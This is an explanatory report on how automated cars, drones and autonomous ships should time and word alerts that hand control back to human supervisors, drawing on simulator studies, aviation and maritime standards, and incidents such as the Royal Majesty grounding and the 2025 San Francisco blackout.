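Most of what researchers know about takeover time comes from driving simulators. Participants let a simulated car drive, often while they read or watch a film, until it signals them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually recognise when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

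One meta-analysis in their review, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covered 520 results from earlier studies. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the individual means ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Three of the experiments in the review show where some of the variation comes from:

| Experiment | Drivers and activity | Situation | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
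| Körber and colleagues (2016) | Young, no other activity | Urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) |
| | Young, no other activity | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) |
| | Young, on the phone | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) |
| | Old, no other activity | Urgent, heavy traffic | 3.41 s (1.39) |
| Li and colleagues (2018) | Young, reading | Not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 s (1.79) |
| | Old, reading | Not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 s (1.84) |
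| Yoon and colleagues (2019) | All ages, watching a video, visual alert only | Urgent, light traffic | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| | All ages, watching a video, alert by sight, sound and touch | Urgent, light traffic | 1.95 s (1.07) |

"Urgent" here means that the driver had a time budget (the time the car allows for the takeover) of eight seconds or less before a collision, or was told to react as fast as possible. "Not urgent" means a time budget of at least 15 seconds, or no foreseeable collision.

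Körber and colleagues tested 36 younger and 36 older drivers. Going from light to heavy traffic added about a second to their response times, whereas a phone conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds. Age made no significant difference, although Li and colleagues found older drivers slower. The results may differ because Li's drivers were reading and had to look up, while Körber's could keep watching the road as they talked on the phone.

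A newer simulator experiment also suggests that the situation on the road matters more than mental load. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had each participant deal with a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road. Participants met both types of hazard with no other task, during a conversation, and during a task that loaded their working memory. The researchers recorded driving, heart rate, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain.

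The type of hazard had the largest effect. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while drivers responded to the crash faster and more steadily. The extra tasks affected the driving less, and the bodily measurements were less consistent. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, since a pedestrian may stop or turn back and the driver has reason to keep watching. But to estimate the takeover time, a car needs to account for what the driver will face after looking up, as well as what a camera pointed at the driver can show.

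All these results depend on how much time the experimenters allowed. Zhang and colleagues found that people given more time generally took longer to respond and drove better afterwards. Someone with seven seconds before a crash grabs the wheel, while someone with thirty may finish a sentence and check the mirrors first. Takeover times from urgent experiments therefore show how quickly people can act under pressure, but people need longer to take over well. Long takeover times from relaxed experiments don't prove that people couldn't have acted sooner.

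Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers on a simulated motorway to take back control when nothing was wrong and there was no time pressure. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, these times are a better guide than those from the emergency experiments.

### Why the mean is the wrong figure

If a designer allowed only the mean takeover time, many drivers would take over too late. Several studies in the review also found that takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Some people take several times as long as the average, though nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second.

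The means and standard deviations in the table give a rough idea of the tail. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with this shape, the figures are:

| | Mean | 95% of drivers respond within | 99% within | 99.9% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young drivers, heavy traffic, no other activity | 3.5 s | 5.7 s | 7.1 s | 9.1 s |
| Older drivers, light traffic, reading | 4.3 s | 7.8 s | 10.3 s | 14.0 s |

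Under this assumption, more than 40% of drivers in each group take longer than the mean. Ten seconds would be enough for nearly all of the young drivers, but about 1 in 80 of the older drivers who were reading would need longer. If a large fleet issued 100,000 demands a day to people like them, about 1,200 would still be unanswered after ten seconds.

Estimates of the slowest response times are the least certain, because experiments with a few dozen people include almost no one that slow. Laboratory volunteers are also awake and sitting in the driver's seat, so curves fitted to their response times don't account for the slowest real drivers, who may be asleep or reaching for something in the back.

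A regulator has to choose how many of the slowest responses the time budget should cover and leave the rest to the car's fallback. The better the fallback, the less a few late responses matter. Regulation 157's ten seconds seem reasonable on this evidence, since most of the measured times are well below that and the car must be able to stop by itself. Ten seconds would be much too short for a car without a dependable fallback.

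### Why a first input does not show understanding

Experimenters measure the first control input because a computer can record it precisely, but it doesn't show whether the driver knows what is happening. A driver may brake because of an alarming sound and only then look for the danger. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios, so that time probably reflects a reflex more than an assessment of the road. This is why their review excludes studies that counted a hand on the wheel or a button press as a takeover.

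Even after making a conscious input, the driver is not yet fully in control. In a simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. If the handover comes just before a sharp bend or a busy junction, the driver may respond promptly and still drive badly.

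Regulation 157 partly addresses this. When a driver responds to a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this if the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver can also switch the system off by braking while holding the wheel or by steering firmly. How firmly they must steer depends partly on a check of their attention.

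A driver can look at the road without understanding it, just as the captain of Flight 006 looked at his instruments throughout without understanding them. Experimenters can test understanding by stopping the simulation just after the takeover and asking where the other vehicles were, or by making the safe response depend on something the driver has to notice, such as a car in the blind spot. These tests give a better estimate of the lead time people need than timing the first movement of the wheel.

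### What simulators leave out

Participants in simulator experiments know that nobody will get hurt and that something will probably happen within the hour. An owner who has used an automated car for months without incident has much less reason to expect a warning, and may have learned from false alarms to ignore its first few seconds.

Takeovers in real cars were, perhaps surprisingly, much faster. The review cites Favarò and colleagues (2019), who collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The mean time for each manufacturer was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the literature, and take this as a sign that simulator results may not apply on the road.

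That may be so, but this comparison can't settle it, because the drivers also differed. The real cars were prototypes driven by test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and take over. The simulator participants were often reading or watching films, as the owners of such cars are supposed to be able to do. This may explain more of the difference than the simulator does. For a car whose driver is free to look away, the slower simulator figures are the better starting point, and real drivers may take even longer.

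### Drones that detect other aircraft

Aviation engineers have linked alert times more directly to measured human responses. A drone's remote pilot can't look out of a window for other aircraft, so larger drones that share airspace with airliners need a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby traffic and alerts the pilot to a developing conflict. RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, published a standard for these systems, DO-365, in 2017.

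Its committee first had to define when action would be too late. It chose the moment a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft, a separation that still leaves plenty of room before a collision. Roughly, a drone is no longer well clear when another aircraft is within 450 feet of it vertically, is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and is about 35 seconds or less from doing so.

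The committee then needed to know how long pilots take to respond. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran human-in-the-loop studies, in which real drone pilots flew simulated missions with air traffic controllers on the radio. They timed each stage of the pilots' responses, from when an alert appeared to when the pilot sent the drone a new course or height. These times included a delay that drivers don't have, because in controlled airspace a pilot normally needs the controller's agreement before leaving the assigned route, and the controller may be talking to someone else.

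This delay is the reason for having separate alerts. After a corrective alert, the pilot has time to agree a manoeuvre with the controller. After a warning alert, the pilot should manoeuvre at once and inform the controller afterwards. The following round figures are an illustration and not NASA's measurements:

| Step | Corrective alert | Warning alert |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, understand and choose a manoeuvre | 10 s | 5 s |
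| Agree it with the controller | 15 s | none |
| Enter and transmit the command | 5 s | 5 s |
| Turn 45 degrees at 3 degrees per second | 15 s | 15 s |
| Margin | 10 s | none |
| Total | 55 s | 25 s |

The standard's figures are similar. On average, a warning alert should come about 25 seconds before the loss of well clear, and a corrective alert a little under a minute before. The warning does not need its own margin because aircraft that lose well clear are still some way from colliding. Airliners have a separate collision alert, covered in a later section, for the last part of an encounter.

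A sum like this has the same weakness as a mean takeover time, because a slow pilot, a busy controller and a fast-approaching aircraft may all be part of the same encounter. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory dealt with this by turning the recorded responses into a statistical model of a pilot whose delay varies from one encounter to the next. They could then simulate very many encounters and count how often the alert came too late. Carmakers could use the same method with takeover times.

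The drone figures aren't directly useful for cars, which meet hazards at much shorter range and whose drivers have no air traffic controller to consult. As in the driving experiments, the participants also met far more conflicts than they would on a real mission. Other industries can still copy the order of the work, which is to define the last safe moment, then measure how long people take to respond, and only then set the timing of the alert.

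### Ample time at sea

The ship code has no such number. In paragraph 8.7.4, the IMO recommends giving the crew or remote operator "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and take control. The code defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. The time therefore has to cover much more than a first movement of the controls, so it describes the goal better than the takeover time used for cars.

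The international collision regulations already use similar wording. They require sailors to take avoiding action "in ample time", also without giving a number. A single figure would make little sense for every ship, because a small coaster can turn away in a fraction of the distance a loaded tanker needs, and the time needed differs between the open ocean and a harbour.

The lead time sum can still give a figure for a particular ship. Suppose two cargo ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, closing the gap by a nautical mile every two minutes. If a remote operator needs five minutes to understand the traffic and choose a manoeuvre, the ship needs two minutes to turn, and the owner wants a three-minute margin, the alert has to come ten minutes before the ships would meet, when they are five nautical miles apart. If the sensors can't reliably identify another ship at that distance,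 the owner has to slow the ship, improve the sensors or have the operator watch continuously.

The operator's five minutes is the most doubtful figure in this example, because there is far less data on remote ship operators than on drivers. In the European MUNIN project, which ended in 2015, researchers used simulators to study a shore control centre for unmanned cargo ships. They were concerned that people ashore lacked "ship sense", the feel for a vessel's motion and surroundings that a mariner on the bridge gets from the deck, the sound of the engine and the view outside. An operator who has to rebuild this from screens may well need longer than an officer on board, but the research was mainly about what operators would fail to perceive, and it didn't give designers a distribution of response times like the one for drivers.

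The code does offer a way to get one, since it recommends involving remote operators in realistic tests of a ship's systems before certification. The owner could time the operators in those tests and set the alerts by the slowest results, and the flag state could require this for approval. Without such measurements, "ample" can mean whatever time the design leaves.

Another paragraph of the code states that those responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Owners who rely on that sentence may assume the operator is constantly ready and allow very little time to take over. But evidence from cars indicates that people who have been supervising passively need time to understand the situation again. It would be safer to read the two paragraphs together and count an operator as prepared only if the alert leaves enough time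 to get ready.

### The cost of warning very early

Alerts can also be sent too early, because predictions are less accurate further into the future. Suppose a car on a motorway measures the sideways speed of a vehicle in the next lane with an error of up to 0.3 metres per second. Two seconds ahead, the predicted position may be wrong by 0.6 metres, which is small enough for the car to predict fairly well whether the vehicle will enter its lane. Ten seconds ahead, the error may be 3 metres, almost the width of a lane.

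Many early alerts will also warn of dangers that pass without the supervisor acting, because the other driver corrects the drift or the other ship turns as its master had planned. These alerts will seem like false alarms to the supervisor, even if the machine's prediction was reasonable at the time. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who noted that drivers can interpret an early request as a false alarm and decide not to respond. An early alert may then leave them less prepared than a later one would have.

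Invented figures show how the trade-off works. For every 100 real dangers, suppose that a monitor could alert the driver at one of three times:

| Lead time | Dangers to which the driver responds in time | Share of alerts that are true | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 40 | 90% | 11 |
| 10 seconds | 95 | 50% | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 98 | 10% | 900 |

Alerting drivers 10 seconds ahead instead of 3 averts 55 more dangers but adds 89 false alarms, which is worthwhile if the dangers are serious. Alerting them 30 seconds ahead averts only 3 more dangers and adds another 800 false alarms. Even that small gain would probably disappear, because drivers would soon respond less reliably.

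The review found a similar pattern in the experiments. Takeovers went better as the time budget rose above what the driver needed, then got worse once it became unnecessarily long. The pattern is qualitative and comes from studies with different tasks and measures, so designers can't use it to find the best time budget. DO-365 also guards against alerts that come too early. Its limit is about 75 seconds before the loss of well clear for a corrective alert and about 55 seconds for a warning alert.

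Liang and colleagues propose adapting the amount of notice to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, so someone deep in a book would get more time than someone looking at the road. This could work well for planned events, where the car can choose when to give notice. It is less useful for unplanned ones, because the car can't announce roadworks before detecting them. The prediction could also be wrong, and a car that underestimates how long a sleepy driver needs could give that driver too little time. A fixed minimum, with extra time for drivers who need it, would limit that risk.

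Another remedy is to send an early notice that requires little of the supervisor, followed later by a demand for action. A car could notify the driver ten minutes ahead that the motorway section ends soon, so that the driver can finish a call, and then issue the transition demand when it is due. This approach also suits uncertain dangers. A ship's master who learns that the waves may exceed the navigation system's limit in four hours can plan to be available, and loses almost nothing if the wind drops.

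## What the report must say and how it is presented

An alert that comes early enough can still fail because the supervisor doesn't understand it. A sufficient report tells the supervisor what is wrong, where, how urgent it is, the confidence level of the machine's assessment, what the machine is doing about it, what the human needs to do, and by when. Not every alert has to put all of this into words. A driver who feels the brakes come on can look up and see the stopped lorry, but a ship's master in an office ashore can't see the ship's surroundings directly, so the message and the screens have to supply everything.

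### Situation awareness and transparency

Researchers usually describe what a supervisor needs to know in terms of situation awareness. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis on vibration cues for drivers, quotes Mica Endsley's 1995 definition. Like the ship code's definition, it has three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting.

Suppose fog closes in around an autonomous ship. The message "camera range 0.5 miles" lets the master perceive the change. Adding "cameras can't detect small boats in time to avoid them" explains what the change means, and "fog likely to last until 18:00" helps the master project what will happen next. If the alert contains only the camera range, the master has to work out the rest, which uses up lead time.

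In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels of what a person knows about a situation into a transparency model, which describes what a machine should show about itself. At level 1, the machine shows its current state, goals and actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. The crew of Flight 006 lacked even level 1, because no display showed that the autopilot was holding the wheel near its limit.

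The model covers most of what a report must include, but it has no separate level for what the machine needs from the human. A supervisor could fully understand the machine's state, reasoning and forecast and still not realise that it is waiting for an answer.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a satellite receiver. At 12:52 the receiver lost the satellite signal because its antenna cable had separated. Except for a few minutes shortly after 13:00, it had no signal for the rest of the voyage.

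The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its compass course and its speed. It marked the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. From then on its small screen showed "SOL", meaning it had no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The receiver could also have triggered a separate external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

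The receiver also marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose designers expected a receiver without a satellite position to send blank fields or stop transmitting, so the autopilot accepted the estimates as satellite positions. The autopilot also calculated where the ship should be and was designed to sound a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But this calculation, like the receiver's, used dead reckoning from the ship's course and speed, so the two estimates drifted together and the alarm never sounded.

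The officers had seen the receiver lose its signal before, usually for a few minutes. The loud alarm had usually sounded then, so its silence this time may have reassured them. They knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage.

Wind and current meanwhile pushed the ship west of its track. On the evening of 10 June there were several signs of this:

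| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:45 | The chief officer sees a radar target where he expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the sun prevents him from confirming it by eye. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer, now on watch, takes no action. |
| 20:42 | A fishing vessel calls the ship by radio. |
| 21:45 | The master asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy. He says he has, although he hasn't. |
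| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead. The second officer takes no action. |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. |

The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. The fishermen later said they had meant to tell the ship that it was in an area where large cruise ships rarely went. Their call, though made by humans, was also an insufficient report because it gave a position but, in the US Coast Guard's view, conveyed no urgency.

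The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The receiver had been estimating the position for about 33.5 hours, so the error had grown by half a mile an hour on average. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It had good reasons to blame the officers. The second officer had reported a buoy he never saw, and a second receiver on the bridge, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. Someone had also left the depth alarm at 0 metres, a setting for use in port. At its usual setting for sea, the alarm should have sounded when the ship crossed shallow water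 in the hour before it grounded.

Still, a better report could have helped every officer who stood a watch. The screen showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, but did not explain that in this mode each new position would be less accurate than the last. The letters stayed the same as the likely error grew from about half a mile after one hour, which hardly matters in the open ocean, to about 12 miles after a day.

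The warnings were also in the wrong place. The master checked the ship's progress on the chart and the radar map, where an estimated position looked just like a satellite position. A warning that data are unreliable should appear wherever people use the data.

### Alert priorities in cockpits and on ships

A bridge or cockpit can produce several alerts at once, so each one needs a priority. The US rule on airliner alerts has three levels, which depend on how soon the crew must know and act. For ships, the IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) has four. Less than six months later, the IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) set out how a ship's bridge should present them:

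| What the crew must do | Cockpit | Ship's bridge | Presentation on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately, because people or the ship are in danger now | Warning | Emergency alarm | Special signals, such as the general emergency alarm |
| Attend and act immediately to avoid a hazard | Warning | Alarm | Flashing light and a sound until someone acknowledges it or the problem ends |
| Attend immediately, and act later if necessary | Caution | Warning | Flashing light and a brief sound |
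| Be aware, and perhaps act later | Advisory | Caution | Steady light, with no need to acknowledge it |

In the cockpit, warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses.

The two schemes use the word "warning" differently. It is the highest priority for a pilot but the third highest for a ship's officer. Under the IMO's 2009 code, a warning needs no immediate attention, but under its 2010 standard it does. A company that hires both pilots and mariners for its remote operations centre would benefit from choosing one scheme and training everyone in it.

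The chirp on the Royal Majesty was too brief and too quiet for a fault that would last the whole voyage. Under the 2010 standard, if nobody acknowledges a warning, the equipment must repeat it or raise it to an alarm within five minutes. If the receiver had repeated its chirp every five minutes, the officers would have had about 400 chances to hear it. But the repetition stops once an officer acknowledges the warning, even without understanding it, and only a steady light remains.

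A fixed priority also suits some faults poorly. Loss of the satellite signal could be a caution in mid-ocean and an alarm near a shoal. The IMO standard recommends checking, before an alert appears, whether other equipment has information that could change the alert's priority. A navigation system that tracks the distance to the nearest shoal could raise the priority as the ship gets closer.

### The ship code's alert principles

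Under the 2010 standard, alerts should give enough detail to identify and address a problem. In Section 13.3 of the new ship code, which builds on that standard, the IMO also recommends that alerts let the operator "sufficiently understand the consequences of the situation" and decide what to do. The letters on the Royal Majesty's receiver lacked this additional information.

The system should give only one alert for each situation, if practicable. Suppose an electrical switchboard fails and cuts the power to a radar, two cameras and a steering pump. Five alerts, one for the switchboard and one for each device, would leave the operator to find the common cause. A single alert could read "Switchboard 2 failed: port radar, two cameras and one steering pump have no power".

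To combine the alerts, the system needs information about which equipment depends on the switchboard. It could also wrongly attribute a failure to the switchboard, for example if the radar failed at the same moment for an unrelated reason. The operator would then restore the power and expect the radar to come back. The 2010 standard restricts combining alerts because operators need extra time to open a combined alert and find the details. It allows compulsory alerts to be combined only if they are of the same kind, and requires each new one to trigger the combined alert again. The standard would therefore not permit a switchboard message that only grouped unlike alerts. The system would have to diagnose the common cause and report that.

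The code also recommends keeping alerts, especially high-priority ones, to a minimum and handling alerts from all systems consistently.

An alert's sound should guide the operator to the workstation for the function concerned, where the operator can call up the cause and related information. A collision alarm, for example, should appear where the operator can see the traffic and change course. Colleagues may see the alert on their own screens, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to silence or acknowledge it. This prevents someone at another desk from silencing an alarm because they assume the right person has heard it. The other relevant workstations should show whatever the operator does with the alert.

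These principles are sensible but hard to enforce. The code sets no limit on alerts per hour and gives no method for testing whether an operator has understood the consequences. An owner could test understanding by showing operators an alert during pre-certification trials and asking what will happen if they do nothing.

### Alarm loads on ships

A well-written message may go unread if it arrives among dozens of others. To study this problem, the ship classification society Lloyd's Register sent researchers aboard 15 ships for up to 14 days at a time. They surveyed 65 watchkeepers and collected more than 12 years of alarm and event logs, according to *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024). They also recorded the alarm load on the bridges of two modern sister ships that fully complied with the IMO's 2010 standard.

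The study's foreword describes the alarm problem as an unintended result of combining many individual alarm requirements in one ship. Each requirement may be reasonable when a regulator or manufacturer considers it alone. But if a ship has 60 systems that each produce one alert every six hours, the crew gets ten alerts an hour, or 40 in a four-hour watch. If one manufacturer halved its system's alerts, the crew would hardly notice.

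Someone therefore has to review the alerts for the whole ship. The ship code recommends such a review, based on how the owner plans to operate the ship. The review matters more for an autonomous ship, because its automation adds alerts to the conventional ones. It should also cover failures, because an average of ten alerts an hour could mean six quiet hours followed by 60 alerts in ten minutes.

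### The Boeing 737 MAX's missing message

Reducing alerts is risky if it removes the one that explains the others. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had many alerts, but none identified the original fault.

The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" was meant to appear when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. By mistake, the software made this message depend on an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so more than 80% of the aircraft could not show it. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

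On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading set off a stall warning and led to alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. It also activated MCAS, an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew had to deal with these effects without a message naming their common cause. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, and its crew didn't get such a message either.

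Boeing maintained that the message was supplementary and that pilots could fly the aircraft safely without it. The message might not have saved either flight, because the pilots would have learned what was wrong, but not that MCAS was moving the tail or that they needed to switch off the electric trim to stop it. In Chen's model, the message would have described the state of a sensor but not the actions of the automation.

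The Indonesian investigators nevertheless listed its absence as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, partly because it had deprived the mechanics of a clue that would have pointed to the faulty sensor. The same aircraft had flown with that sensor the day before and landed safely, but its crew couldn't record a message that never appeared. A report can therefore be useful even when it comes too late or contains too little for the person at the controls, as long as it reaches the people who can repair the machine.

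### Experiments on where and how to present alerts

A message also has to reach someone who is looking at something else. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, used a driving simulator to test takeover requests shown either on a head-up display in the driver's line of sight to the road or on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. The 29 participants typed city names or searched for shapes on a separate tablet. When they noticed a request, they had seven seconds to press a button and steer around a hazard.

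They missed 3 requests on the head-up display and 15 on the tablet beside the wheel. When they did respond, they took an average of 2.6 seconds with the head-up display and 2.8 with the tablet. If missed requests count as seven seconds, responses were 0.6 seconds faster on average with the head-up display, a statistically significant difference. In city driving at lower speeds, the advantage was about 0.75 seconds. On faster country roads, responses were slightly slower with the head-up display, but not significantly.

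Much of the advantage came from participants who paid less attention to the road. The researchers grouped the drivers by where they looked. The 15 who looked more at their tasks and less at the road missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the lower tablet. The other 14 drivers responded equally fast to both displays. A head-up display therefore seems most useful for drivers who are absorbed in something else, even though they have to look up to see it.

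Gomaa and colleagues propose choosing the warning's position to suit the situation. They suggest, for example, using the lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. This is odd, because the head-up display was faster in the city setting, which this experiment treated as simple. Moving the warning around could also make it harder to find, a problem that showing it in both places would avoid. Regulation 157 requires a sound or a vibration as well, so a real driver should depend less on the display's position than the participants did.

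Touch can reach a driver whose eyes and ears are busy. Pandey tested how much information vibrations can convey by having 134 students play a game on a phone while a simulated car drove itself. Half of them wore an armband that vibrated in a different pattern for each of five situations: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. These students had spent ten minutes learning the patterns.

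Students with the armband correctly identified 4.3 of the 5 situations on average, compared with 3.3 for those without it, and their game scores were no worse. The benefit was less consistent on questions at Endsley's three levels. The armband significantly improved perception in the accident and the traffic jam, understanding in the traffic jam and the encounter with an animal, and projection only when the road was closed. Each question had few answers, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits. The vibrations helped little with roadworks, probably because that pattern felt too much like the one for an animal.

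The students with the armband looked up at the road 36 times on average, compared with 134 times for the others. Pandey counts this as a success because the cues let them keep playing, but looking up less could be a drawback for a supervisor who must catch what the machine misses. In the experiment, the car gave a cue before every event, so trusting it did the students no harm. They also never had to take over the driving, only to name each situation, which is easier.

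Other experiments Pandey reviews suggest that a vibration should carry little information when the driver has to act quickly. Drivers touched the steering wheel sooner after a plain seat vibration than after a moving pattern meant to show a direction. Warnings that engage several senses generally produce faster takeovers than purely visual ones, but drivers find them more annoying. It makes sense to reserve them for urgent alerts and use a single vibration or a line of text for the rest.

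### When an explanation helps

At four words a second, a driver needs five seconds to read a 20-word explanation, and a car at 130 km/h covers about 180 metres in that time. A spoken version would take around eight seconds, which is most of the time available if the driver has ten seconds to take over.

A short reason can still be worth including. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015), 64 people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Messages that gave only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. People drove better with messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and preferred them. Giving both led to the safest driving but more negative feelings. The reason probably helped more than the action because drivers can feel a car brake but may not have seen the obstacle.

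Longer explanations are more useful when the supervisor has to choose between plans. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested Chen's model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. A computer recommended a plan for each mission, but its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. Participants chose better when the display added the computer's reasoning, and better still when it added its projections and uncertainty. They took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. But they weren't responding to an emergency, so the result doesn't show that a driver with only seconds to respond could use the same display.

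An explanation also lets the supervisor check the alert, which makes people less likely to ignore it. To allow this, it has to give evidence that the supervisor can compare with another source. For example, "Collision risk high" gives a ship's master nothing to check, while "Radar shows a vessel 2 miles ahead, cameras show nothing" makes clear where to look and why the system is unsure.

A warning should summarise the uncertainty that matters to the operator, rather than show all of the machine's internal processing. In the last few seconds before the Tempe crash, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. A display of each change would have flickered between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" too fast for the operator to understand. "Unidentified object near path" would have been more useful to her.

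An alert works best when it gives the supervisor the necessary action first, with a reason of a few words, and provides further detail only if asked. The IMO's 2010 standard supports this by recommending that alert messages include decision-making aids, as far as practicable, and that an explanation be available on request. For dangers only seconds away, the explanation can wait until the supervisor has acted.

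### A worked report

Suppose an autonomous cargo ship loses its satellite signal at 14:05, as the Royal Majesty did. It is travelling at 14 knots with nobody on board, and its master is in a remote operations centre. At 18:00 its planned track will pass 2 miles from a shoal. A bare alarm would show:

**GPS FAIL**

This names the faulty equipment, but the master has to work out whether it matters and how soon. A sufficient message could begin:

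**WARNING: Position unreliable. Confirm by radar at 17:00. Risk of grounding from 18:00.**

The master can read this in about four seconds. The details underneath, which the master can read next, would complete the report:

| Part of the report | Message |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | Satellite signal lost at 14:05. Position is now an estimate. |
| Where | About 55 miles before the shoal |
| How urgent | No immediate danger. Track passes 2 miles from the shoal at 18:00. |
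| How sure | Signal loss confirmed by both receivers. Position error could grow by 0.5 miles an hour, to about 2 miles by 18:00. |
| What the ship is doing | Keeping to its planned course and speed, using estimated positions |
| What it needs | Compare the radar picture with the charted coastline and enter a corrected position |
| By when | 17:00, which leaves an hour to change course or stop |

The ship should show its estimated position on the chart as a circle that grows with the possible error, so that anyone looking at the chart can see the problem. It should also update the message as conditions change. If the master corrects the position early, at 15:00, the error could still grow to 1.5 miles by 18:00, leaving only half a mile between the ship and the shoal. In that case, the ship should keep the warning on the screen and request another check at 17:00.

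## When one supervisor watches many machines

The cargo ship's master in the last example had one ship to deal with and several hours to act. A person who supports a whole fleet may receive an equally clear report and still answer too late because other reports arrived first. The best-documented case is driverless taxis, whose operators already rely on small teams to help thousands of cars.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

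When a driverless taxi meets a situation it can't resolve, it sends a question to a person in a remote operations centre. That person looks at information from the car, such as camera images, and sends back an answer. The car takes the answer into account and continues driving itself. Engineers call this remote assistance. In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

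California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses this distinction in rules it adopted in April 2026. A remote assistant may give the car information or advice, set it a new goal, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. Anyone who performs part of the driving in real time is a remote driver and must meet stricter requirements. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department took both definitions from an engineering standard after companies complained that its draft didn't match industry practice.

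A remote driver has to concentrate on one car, and any delay in the connection is dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels almost 7 metres during a half-second delay. A remote assistant can usually take much longer to answer, because the car has stopped or can keep driving safely in the meantime. One assistant can therefore help many cars in turn, although a car that has stopped to wait may be blocking the road.

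Assistants also deal with events that the car can't handle. After a driverless Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car would occasionally also send a remote assistant a request to confirm its choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

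Normally, an assistant signals the safest action and the car proceeds (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced a suspension of its service a little after 7 p.m. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. They were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

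On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. The counts below come from Waymo, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), and the California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

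| What happened | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | California State Assembly |
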